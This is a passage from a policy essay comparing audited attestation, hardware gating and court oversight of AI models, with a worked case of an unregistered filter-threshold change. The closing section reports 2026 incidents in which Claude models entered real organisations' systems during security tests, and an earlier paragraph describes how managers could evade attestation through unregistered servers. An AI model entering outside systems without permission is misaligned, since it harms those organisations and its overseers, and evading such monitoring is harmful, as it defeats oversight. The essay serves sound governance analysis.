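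Independent courts are a better safeguard. One option in Anthropic's framework is an agency that can act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing or inadequate evaluation, and only by suing the developer. In an emergency it could restrict a model temporarily, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it. Gating would weaken this protection because a chip that needs a licence stays off until the authority issues one, so officials could stop a company by doing nothing.

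Other countries would object too, because most of them import their AI chips. Ansari contrasts remote off-switches with nuclear inspections, which countries consent to and which do not let inspectors shut down a reactor from abroad. Strict controls may also encourage a rival country to make its own chips sooner. Neither those chips nor the millions already sold would have a gate.

Every design raises privacy concerns, but the amount of information at risk differs. The register in audited attestation holds hashes and totals, which reveal little about any customer. The auditor may still have to read a conversation when a sampled record fails a check, and the independent body should publish how often that happens. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification cannot coexist, which seems right, so a regime can only keep such exceptions rare and disclose them.

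Large developers might also welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 1% of that revenue, but would cost one with $50 billion only 0.01%.

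The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The audits in Illinois apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic's proposal has a similar limit, with an alternative test based on research spending. Such exemptions work well for audits but would be harder to build into chips, because the same GPU may belong to a start-up one year and a large developer the next. Open-weight models also have no central service to audit, so strict rules for closed models could push some customers towards models that nobody monitors, which is a reason to keep the cost of attestation low.

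A hardware seal could also make people trust an unsafe model. Publishing narrow results would reduce this risk. A monthly statement might read: "The registered filter ran on 99.2% of logged requests. It missed 6% of the auditor's attacks. Nobody checked internal use." Few readers would mistake that for proof of safety, but a developer might quote only the first sentence in its advertisements. The authority should treat this as a misleading claim.

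### An unannounced change to a filter

Suppose a developer rents machines from a cloud company and serves a closed model to a bank and many other customers under audited attestation. The registered filter blocks any request that scores above 0.5 for danger. At 2 p.m., after complaints about needless refusals, an engineer raises the limit to 0.8 on one group of servers, which handles 2,000 requests a minute, without registering the change.

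1. The bank's software receives a receipt with a policy hash that is not on the register. It learns that the rules have changed, though not how, and sends its next requests to servers with registered settings.
2. The independent body finds the same hash in the servers' next report. It marks the hash as unregistered and alerts the developer and the auditor.
3. The developer traces the change to the engineer and restores the old limit at 3:10 p.m. The new limit has by then applied to 140,000 requests. The developer runs the old filter over its stored copies to find the ones it would have blocked.
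4. The cloud company confirms how many machines the developer was renting, and the auditor checks that all of them sent reports. The cloud company cannot read the requests.
5. The auditor receives both settings files in confidence and tests them. The higher limit lowers the share of harmful requests that the filter catches from 95% to 88%. It also reduces wrongful refusals from one harmless request in 1,000 to one in 5,000.
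6. The authority reads the auditor's report and decides what to do. The public learns that unregistered settings handled 140,000 requests over 70 minutes.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, about 14 of the 140,000 were harmful, and the change let through roughly one more of them. The new filter also allowed about 112 harmless requests that the old one would have blocked, so the developer's investigators would have to look through about 113 conversations to find the harmful one. If customers encrypted the logs with their own keys, the developer would need their help to run this check.

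The auditor might decide the new limit is better and approve it. The main fault is that one engineer could change it alone. A sensible authority would probably issue a warning, require two people to approve each change, and fine the developer only if it kept repeating the mistake.

Dishonest managers would be harder to catch, because they would leave the registered servers unchanged and send selected customers to an unregistered one. The bank's software would refuse to connect, but a customer whose software did not check for registration would notice nothing. The best lead would be the cloud company's records, which would list more machines than the register.

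With voluntary attestation, the bank would have seen the unfamiliar hash but could only have asked the developer about it. Mandatory gating might have missed the change, since the weights were the same and the model's certificate would still have been valid. If the certificate had also covered the filter's settings, the servers would have stopped at 2 p.m. They would also have stopped if the engineer had been fixing a newly discovered weakness, unless the authority could issue a provisional certificate within minutes.

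### The 2026 test incidents under such a regime

Receipts and attestation would not have revealed the 2026 incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The filters were off on purpose, so accurate receipts would have recorded the runs as exempt. Attestation could have confirmed which models were running, but not that the test network was connected to the internet.

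The register of research exemptions could have helped if it included the conditions of each test. Anthropic would have registered the tests as offline, and a monitor on the test network could have raised an alarm at the first outside connection. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic first reported might then have been discovered in April instead of July. An ordinary firewall can raise this alarm, and signed records would only help outsiders trust its log. For those three incidents, the monitor would have had to be in the environment Irregular supplied, because taps in a developer's own data centre do not capture traffic that leaves from a contractor's machines.

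If the system had numbered every test run when it started, investigators could also have seen in July that their search had missed some transcripts, including those of the fourth incident. An embedded evaluator could have given a second opinion on whether the models had behaved recklessly.

Gating would probably not have prevented the incidents. Evaluators have to test a model before anyone can certify it, so the authority would have had to license the tests.

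The authority might not have received a report either. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by deaths, injuries, the harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 has a similar definition, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Anthropic reported nothing on that scale and judged its models reckless, which is different from deceiving their developer. The incidents therefore probably fall outside all three laws and the definition Anthropic had proposed in June.

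A combined regime would need a broader reporting duty that covers any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does little damage. The reporting period would also have to start when a monitor raises an alarm. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts only once the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, which can be months after the event.
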